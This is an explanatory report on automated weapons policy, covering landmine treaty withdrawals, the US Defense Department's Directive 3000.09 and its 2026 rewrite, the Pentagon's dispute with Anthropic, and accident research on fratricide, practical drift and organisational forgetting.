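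Fear of fratricide probably restrains a defender less than an attacker. In 1991, American commanders expected to drive across the ground they might have mined. An army that fortifies its own border can map its minefields and plan around them, at least until it has to counter-attack. Finland and Poland therefore have less reason than those commanders had to avoid mines to protect their own soldiers, but the mines would still endanger civilians who live near the border.

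The withdrawals suggest that a legal ban is weakest where an invasion seems most likely, but some threatened countries still accept the ban. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. The many remaining members far from such threats are weaker evidence of the ban's strength, since they give up little by keeping it.

The five governments knew the harm mines do when they left, but judged the threat from Russia to be worse. When the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, they still promised to protect civilians in war.

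The ban slowed the return of mines, because these governments had to give six months' notice of withdrawal and then rebuild stocks they had destroyed. Finland regained the right to use anti-personnel mines in January 2026 but does not plan to start making them until 2028.

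## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense permits most automatic weapons on conditions set out in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The department issued a revised version on 25 January 2023.

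Unlike the limits on Patriot, which followed particular deaths and applied to one weapon, the directive is a general rule that also covers weapons that have never failed. It binds the department's own officials and commanders, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. Patriot in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special therefore fit the definition. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so it and the Department were using similar terms for different things.

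A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The computer may find, track, identify and prioritize them and choose the moment to fire. A missile sent against a particular tank formation that an operator selected is semi-autonomous. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

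### Review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials at two points:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design. It has to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", limit engagements to the time and area the commander intends, and account for risks to anything that is not a target.
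2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials then check test results, training, whether operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and whether someone will monitor it in service.
3. If the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon goes through both steps again.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they are not designed to work autonomously in any mode. So are some non-lethal weapons used against equipment, such as jammers. The most important exemption for air defence covers operator-supervised weapons that fire only at materiel (equipment, not people) and defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The table applies these rules to some examples.

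| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes on a tank formation an operator chose | No, semi-autonomous |
| Patriot firing automatically at missiles aimed at an occupied base | No, supervised local defence |
| Automatic gun on a crewless ship, supervised from elsewhere, firing at attack drones | No, supervised defence of a crewless vessel |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes |
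| Gun that fires automatically at people approaching a base | Yes, because people are not materiel |
| Land mine | No, because the directive excludes mines |

The exemptions remove only the senior review. The requirements for testing, training, legal review and understandable controls still apply.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to review the weapon afterwards.

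The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Fratricide by misidentification fits that definition. Failures include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications, as well as software faults. Nearly all the provisions on unintended engagements aim to prevent them. Monitoring may lead to further testing, and the weapon must be quick to reprogram, but no clause requires a commander to restrict a weapon that has hit friendly forces or to report the incident.

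### Did the 2003 shootdowns shape the directive?

The directive's link to Patriot is plausible but poorly documented. Neither version mentions Patriot or the 2003 shootdowns. Paul Scharre, the former official who later described the Aegis settings in *Army of None*, led the group that drafted the 2012 text, according to the introduction to his commentary on the revision (Scharre 2023). His role does not show which accidents the group had in mind.

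Parts of the rule resemble what investigators recommended after 2003, including realistic tests, better displays and training in the limits of the machine's autonomy. Its exemption for saturation attacks also closely matches Patriot's missile defence role. However, the drafters could have learned the same lessons about displays and training from the Vincennes incident, and American air defence already required "positive human control" without defining it. The resemblance suggests that the drafters were working on the same problem, but it doesn't show that the 2003 shootdowns prompted the rule.

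*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, lists advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and changes in the security environment as reasons for the 2023 revision. It does not list an accident as a reason.

### The directive applied to 2003

If the 2023 text had been in force during the invasion of Iraq, the senior review would probably have made no difference, because the batteries were defending against ballistic missiles under crew supervision. The other requirements might have helped, as the table shows.

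| Requirement | Likely effect in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Displays show which actions the system will take by itself | Might have saved White, if the tactical director had seen that readying the launchers would fire them |
| Commanders use the weapon as its designers, testers and trainers intended | Might have saved White, because keeping launchers on standby in automatic mode was a wartime improvisation |
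| The service certifies that operators are trained | Might have helped in both cases, if the training had taught crews to doubt the display |
| Realistic testing | Little, unless someone acted on the results, since earlier tests had already exposed misclassified tracks |

None of these requirements would have repaired the Tornado's transponder, loaded the missing IFF codes or moved the return route. If the battery's crew did consent to the shot, the weapon was working semi-autonomously, which the directive was meant to encourage.

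The F-16 case is harder to classify. If the crew was in a shelter, nobody was supervising the Patriot. But the directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene, so a commander could argue that an unattended battery still qualified for the exemption.

Since 2012 the directive has required the services to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, was still recording shortfalls in Patriot training in 2017.

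### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

A 2017 amendment, recorded in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), only updated titles and references. The 2023 revision changed more, and the table compares it with the original, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels" | The same words | None |
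| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| What testing and training achieve | They "will ensure" that the weapon works as expected | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
| Testing after later changes | Tests for every new operating state | Tests as DOT&E directs | Looser |
| AI | No specific provisions | Tests of AI, and ethical principles | Tighter |
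| Checks in the senior review | Five before development, six before fielding | Seven at each stage | Tighter |
| Exempt defences | Bases and vehicles with people in them | Also crewless vehicles, and networked weapons located elsewhere | Looser |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on a crewless platform must not start choosing targets | No such rule | Looser |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception | Looser |

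Two of the losses are smaller than they look. Weapons designed to choose their own targets after losing contact are no longer prohibited outright, but they would now count as autonomous and so need permission through the senior review unless another exemption applied. The services must also still carry out legal reviews under a separate clause, which the waiver does not cover.

The revision also replaced "human operator" with "operator" in the definitions. That sounds ominous, but both versions define an operator as a person.

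The more important change is a new sentence in the definition of failure, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding risk by never firing. This makes explicit the trade-off that air defence crews have always faced, but doesn't indicate what level is acceptable. The definition of an unintended engagement, however, is now broader, because the 2012 version required some damage and the 2023 version requires only the use of force. The Gettysburg's shot at the second jet, which missed, would count under the newer wording.

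According to Garamone's article, the department says the core of the directive stayed the same. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) cited experts who saw the longer text, 24 pages instead of 15, as a clearer path to approval that still forbade nothing. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically and considered it inadequate for that reason. *US killer robot policy*, from ICRAC, a campaign group for robot arms control, had argued earlier that people were wrong to see even the 2012 directive as cautious.

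The comparison mostly supports the department. The revision clarified the process and added checks for weapons that go through the review, but it also widened the exemption for defensive weapons such as Patriot and Phalanx.

The effect of the added checks depends on how many weapons go through the review, and there is little public information on that. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were under review. Congress has since required more reporting from the department, but these requirements give it no veto. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive, and the act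 for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In January 2026 the department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, announced it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. That April it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text suggests that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

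On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the stated aim was to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That aim is compatible with either a stricter or a looser rule.

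Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the new directive would be looser. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a hasty update posed to American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). One of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Three months after the F-15Es went down over Kuwait, fratricide had become an explicit part of the argument over the directive.

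The 90 days ran out on 3 September. At United Nations talks in Geneva that month, the United States and Russia pressed for changes to a draft agreement on autonomous weapons. Negotiators removed a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an account of a Washington Post report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, also reports that American officials were still revising their own directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

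The department has been moving faster in other ways. In a 28 September memo on weapons against drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may fire. Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

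### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's best-known argument over fully autonomous weapons was with Anthropic, which had a contract to supply its Claude AI models to the military. Early in 2026 the department wanted Anthropic to accept any lawful use of the models. Anthropic agreed to most uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove necessary for national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable to run them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons that worked without human involvement, but objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces could use a tool they had bought. At the end of February Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a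 label that threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic sued.

The stated positions on the weapons themselves were fairly close, so the main disagreement was over who sets the limit. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would include them once the senior officials had approved them. The department could also relax the directive later, and a supplier that had relied on it would have no say. The department's concern was reasonable too, because a commander under attack can't depend on software whose maker might object to how he uses it.

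Memorandum 11 adopted the department's position on that question. According to Small Wars Journal, it requires agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Any waiver lasts at most a year and must be reported, terms stricter than those for waivers under Directive 3000.09.

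### Is a written rule harder to reverse?

Directive 3000.09 has been in force for fourteen years under three presidents, far longer than the standby order of 2003. Replacing it takes a new text and a signature, and the attempt in 2026 drew a senator's questions, press coverage and competing bills before the department had published anything. That publicity is a modest obstacle, since presidents repeatedly reversed American policy on landmines, which was also in writing.

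A written policy does not by itself ensure that projects follow it. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI. When GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO official who led the review pointed out that the principles were in a memo rather than a department instruction. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

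The directive carries more weight than that memo, but a force can change its practice without amending it. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A change in how units use such a weapon could remove the operator's decision. Combatant commanders would then need approval under the directive, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether they had asked for it.

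Mass missile attacks put pressure on operating practices, but they have also never tested the directive, because it exempts supervised defences. A commander who switches Patriot to automatic during a raid doesn't have to break the rule or request a waiver. The directive's long life is therefore good evidence that a written policy can last in Washington, but not that it restrains a battery under fire.

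A law would be harder to undo than a directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the duty of human judgement and the existing review process into statute, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require a means of stopping the weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a repository of failures and near misses, which the directive lacks. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would rely on DOT&E to check that they work, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

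The House passed its version of the defence bill in July. By 17 November the Senate had not taken up its committee's text, and staff from the two chambers were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills will expire, and the review process will still be based on a directive that the department can rewrite.

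## Why organisations remember or forget an accident

Some limits on automated weapons have lasted only days and others more than a decade. Accident researchers have several explanations for the difference. Most of their evidence comes from nuclear plants, space programmes and hospitals, but one of the best-known theories came from studying a fratricide.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems combining interactive complexity and tight coupling will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Patriot has both properties, since interference between radars can produce a false missile track and a launch can follow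 within seconds.

Perrow's theory predicts more about whether a safeguard works than about how long it lasts, because each safeguard adds a part that can interact with the others. In 2003, commanders put launchers on standby as a safeguard, but the combination of standby and automatic mode meant that a routine order caused a launch.

Perrow also saw a dilemma over authority, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control because there is no time to improvise. Patriot's commanders faced both problems. The isolated crew that shot down the Tornado decided without knowing the wider situation, and the Air Force's later control over every shot was too slow for ballistic missiles.

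Hawley calls the 2003 fratricides normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The label fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown, because the Army's own tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. If Perrow's theory holds, later accidents should come from new interactions between parts rather than from known faults that nobody repaired. IFF performed badly in exercises before 2003, in Iraq, and again on the Gettysburg, so much of the record looks like neglect.

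### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. They found that these organisations trained constantly, looked for small errors, duplicated important checks, and let the person who knew most decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. On this view, a restriction lasts as long as people keep expecting the machine to fail.

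Hawley writes that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He adds that several organisations that do meet it had to build separate subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations.

The Berkeley group mostly described organisations that already had good records, so it could not show that the habits caused the records. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the history of American nuclear forces, which had avoided an accidental detonation. He found many close calls, some of which the backup systems had helped to cause, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better. The Gettysburg was escorting an aircraft carrier, the Berkeley group's classic example, so reliable habits on a flight deck evidently do not spread by themselves to the carrier's escorts.

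### Practical drift

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer wounded by friendly fire in Grenada in 1983, studied the 1994 shootdown of Black Hawk helicopters by two American F-15s patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Almost everyone involved was doing what their own unit normally did. The written rules required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but the Black Hawks routinely went in earlier. The helicopters were sending an IFF code meant for use outside the zone, and they were on a different radio frequency from the fighters. An airborne radar crew was supposed to control both groups of aircraft, but it did not warn the fighter pilots even though it had information about the helicopters.

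Snook called the cause practical drift, the slow separation of what units do from what the written procedure requires. It works like this:

1. After a failure, a headquarters writes a strict rule for the worst case, in which several units depend closely on one another.
2. On most days they hardly depend on one another, and the rule only slows the work.
3. Somebody takes a shortcut. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the shortcut as the normal procedure.
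4. Other units adapt in their own ways, and each assumes that the rest still follow the written rule.
5. A rare situation brings the units together with no time to spare, and the assumptions prove false.
6. The headquarters writes a stricter rule, which is a greater nuisance, and the cycle begins again.

Skipping a consent step can look sensible to everyone who does it. In an invented example, a battery that skips the step has an accident once every 20 years on average. A soldier who serves there for two years has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no accident, and saves a little time every day. If 60 batteries skip the step, the army has about three accidents a year.

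The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process at NASA, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers knew that the seals in its booster rockets were faulty. According to Columbia Magazine, their repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and the agency came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. NASA's managers knew about the risk and got used to it, whereas the units in Snook's case did not know how far the others had departed from the rules.

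If drift is the main danger, a restriction should weaken fastest where it slows crews every day, where they can relax it without being noticed, and where the last accident is long past. The Air Force's control of Patriot's engagement authority should therefore last longer than a setting such as Weapon Safe, because a battery can break the Air Force's rule only by firing without permission. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017, but there is no public record of how crews set Weapon Safe over the same years, so the two cannot be compared.

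Units can also adapt locally to improve safety. The Patriot units that put their launchers on standby in 2003 were trying to be more careful, although their method was flawed.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied whether attention to safety fades after an accident. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), they developed a theory from NASA's loss of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tested it on companies that introduced new drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons. Those companies then filed significantly fewer patent applications, tested drugs more and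 published more on clinical trials, which the researchers took as signs that attention had moved from innovation to safety. The effect of the error later weakened, other priorities returned, and new errors followed. Polidoro said that no company in the sample had maintained safety and innovation equally well.

The university's account does not give the size of either change, and the measures track what companies paid attention to, not how many patients they harmed. The researchers also counted a regulator's refusal to approve a drug as a serious error, although the safeguard had worked in that case.

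Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's 2010 study covered more than 4,600 space launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year they kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If the loss continued at the same yearly rate, they would lose half of what they had learned from a failure in about six years. About a fifth would remain after fourteen years, the interval between the 2003 shootdowns and Hawley's 2017 assessment.

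That calculation may be too neat. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a common way of measuring such learning, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures, can find learning where there is none. The paper reports a test of the method on simulated runs of 1,000 events, in which every event had the same 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. About half of the runs gave statistically significant results, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

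Part of the problem is the order of events. Every run of successes between two failures ends in a failure, so the risk seems to rise as successes accumulate and to fall once the next failure is added to the total, as if someone had learned from it.

The article also applies the method to American liver transplants. The results suggested that centres learned from patients' deaths, but the apparent learning was about twice as large when deaths were randomly assigned. A more reliable method, applied to about 111,700 transplants, compared each operation with the previous one at the same centre. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of roughly 1 per cent. A bad spell at a centre could explain this increase, but learning should have lowered the risk.

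The article lists Madsen and Desai among the studies that used similar methods, but does not claim to refute them. Their model also let old experience fade, which may reduce one of the distortions. Still, the 89 per cent figure is too uncertain for a commander to predict from it when a lesson will be forgotten.

Organisations can miss the lesson of a failure when the outcome is lucky. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation at launch but came home safely, and NASA barely investigated. The next year a similar loss of foam destroyed Columbia, and an investigative commission conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes research on two decades of NASA's uncrewed flights, in which Madsen found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis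 on safety. Warnings therefore become scarcer when they are most needed. The Patriot close calls of 1991, which survive only as anecdotes, fit the same pattern.

An organisation can also forget a lesson because its safety measures work. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, simulated a company whose attention to safety rises after an error and then declines, as does its knowledge after a delay. Simulated companies that took safety seriously made fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The simulation uses no new data and shows only what follows from its assumptions, but the logic applies to a rollback that works, since each year without an accident makes it harder for a new crew to see why the restriction exists.

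### What carries over to armed forces

| Finding from civilian organisations | Does it apply to armed forces? |
|---|---|
| Staff turnover erodes lessons | Yes, and perhaps more strongly, because armies move people between jobs by design |
| Long periods without an accident breed complacency | Yes, although a battery that never fires learns little from a quiet year |
| New leaders and reorganisations shift priorities | Yes |
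| Investors push attention back to growth | No, but an enemy attack can shift attention much faster |
| Repeated failures show whether a fix works | Hardly, since the launch study had 426 failures and Patriot had two fratricides in 2003 |

NASA is a closer comparison than a drug company because it is a public agency that has a mission and answers to politicians. In The Mason Spirit's *Organizational Learning at NASA* (2010), the political scientist Julianne Mahler describes the agency's efforts to make the lessons of Challenger permanent as uneven, even though it had the findings of a public inquiry to work from.

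The most important difference between drug companies and air defence crews is what competes with safety. A drug company that relaxes after an accident is usually trading patients' safety for new products. An air defence crew that relaxes may be protecting a city, so looser rules don't prove that it has forgotten the accident. It matters whether the person who eased the rule had the authority to do so, knew why it existed, and weighed the old danger against the new one. The governments that left the mine treaty meet all three conditions, whatever one thinks of their decision. A crew that switches off Weapon Safe because it is a nuisance does not, but one that does so with sixteen missiles inbound may still remember the accident.

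### The Army and the Navy compared

Organisations can also teach people to trust a machine too much before any accident happens. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared Patriot with Aegis. The two systems automate much the same tasks, but the services taught their crews to use them differently.

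The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode, and its training consisted of rote drills. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF might be faulty. The researchers thought the Navy had relied more on people and less on automation than the Army had.

The researchers also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. They don't say which incidents, but this supports the reading that the crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot. Neither approach prevented disaster, since the Vincennes' crew misread a correct display. The researchers conclude that an organisation should match its policies to what a system can do and review them as the system changes.

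Two cases are too few to separate the effect of policy from the other differences between them. A cruiser's combat information center holds many more people than a Patriot van, and the Vincennes was fighting gunboats at the time. The study also doesn't compare the accidents with the number of aircraft each service tracked, so it has no error rates. The 1991 manual was written three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show how that crew had learned to think, and the Navy's scepticism may partly have been a response to the accident. The manual also told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the right IFF reply. The Gettysburg's crew made that assumption in 2024, on a night when their IFF kept failing.

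Kahn and colleagues' survey of West Point cadets gives some support to the idea that training matters. Cadets changed their identification of an aircraft after advice a little over half as often as civilians of similar age and education. They did so nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians. However, the cadets had also done better on the practice task, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent, so they had less reason to defer to advice. If a label about testing affects trust this much, an army that tells its crews to trust a system has already influenced many of their decisions.

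### Has a smaller human role become normal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that armed forces automated one air defence task after another over several decades, and that each change looked like a technical improvement that needed no public debate. Operators were left to supervise machines, with only seconds to catch errors and too little understanding of the systems to do so reliably. As this arrangement was repeated, it came to seem an acceptable level of human control, and it could now set the standard for other weapons.

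Bode and Watts draw on a catalogue of more than two dozen air defence systems and on several disasters, including the Vincennes incident, the 2003 shootdowns, and the airliners brought down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. The disasters do not all support the same conclusion. Iran said that the operator in the 2020 case fired without permission, which would be a problem of too much human discretion rather than too little. Bode and Watts rely on Hawley for their account of Patriot, so it does not independently confirm his.

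The restrictions after 2003 are an obvious objection to the idea that a reduced human role had simply become normal, because they show that automation can be reversed. The Air Force took over the firing decision, the Army added Weapon Safe, and Spider later lost its automatic mode altogether.

However, these corrections were narrow. Under Weapon Safe the software still did most of the track classification, and the Pentagon's directive exempts supervised defences from its senior review. That exemption is probably the best evidence for Bode and Watts's argument, because it turned existing practice into policy.

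Another objection is that crews use automation because they have no time to do anything else. Hawley accepts this for saturation attacks, but also warns against operators who distrust the system too much to give it the latitude it needs. If lack of time were the whole explanation, crews would use automatic mode only when missiles arrived in large numbers. The mass raid on Ukraine in May 2023 fits that pattern. Iraq in 2003 does not fit it well, because few missiles came and automatic was still the default.

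In its guidance, the Army justified that default on the grounds that even one ballistic missile leaves a crew little time. That time pressure explains why Patriot has an automatic mode, but crews' habit of trusting the system better explains why they rarely questioned its output. The same habit affected how they treated a descending jet that the software had labelled an anti-radiation missile.

Bode and Watts's warning about other weapons is harder to test. The strongest evidence for it would be a government citing Patriot or Phalanx to justify automatic attacks on targets that a person had plenty of time to examine.
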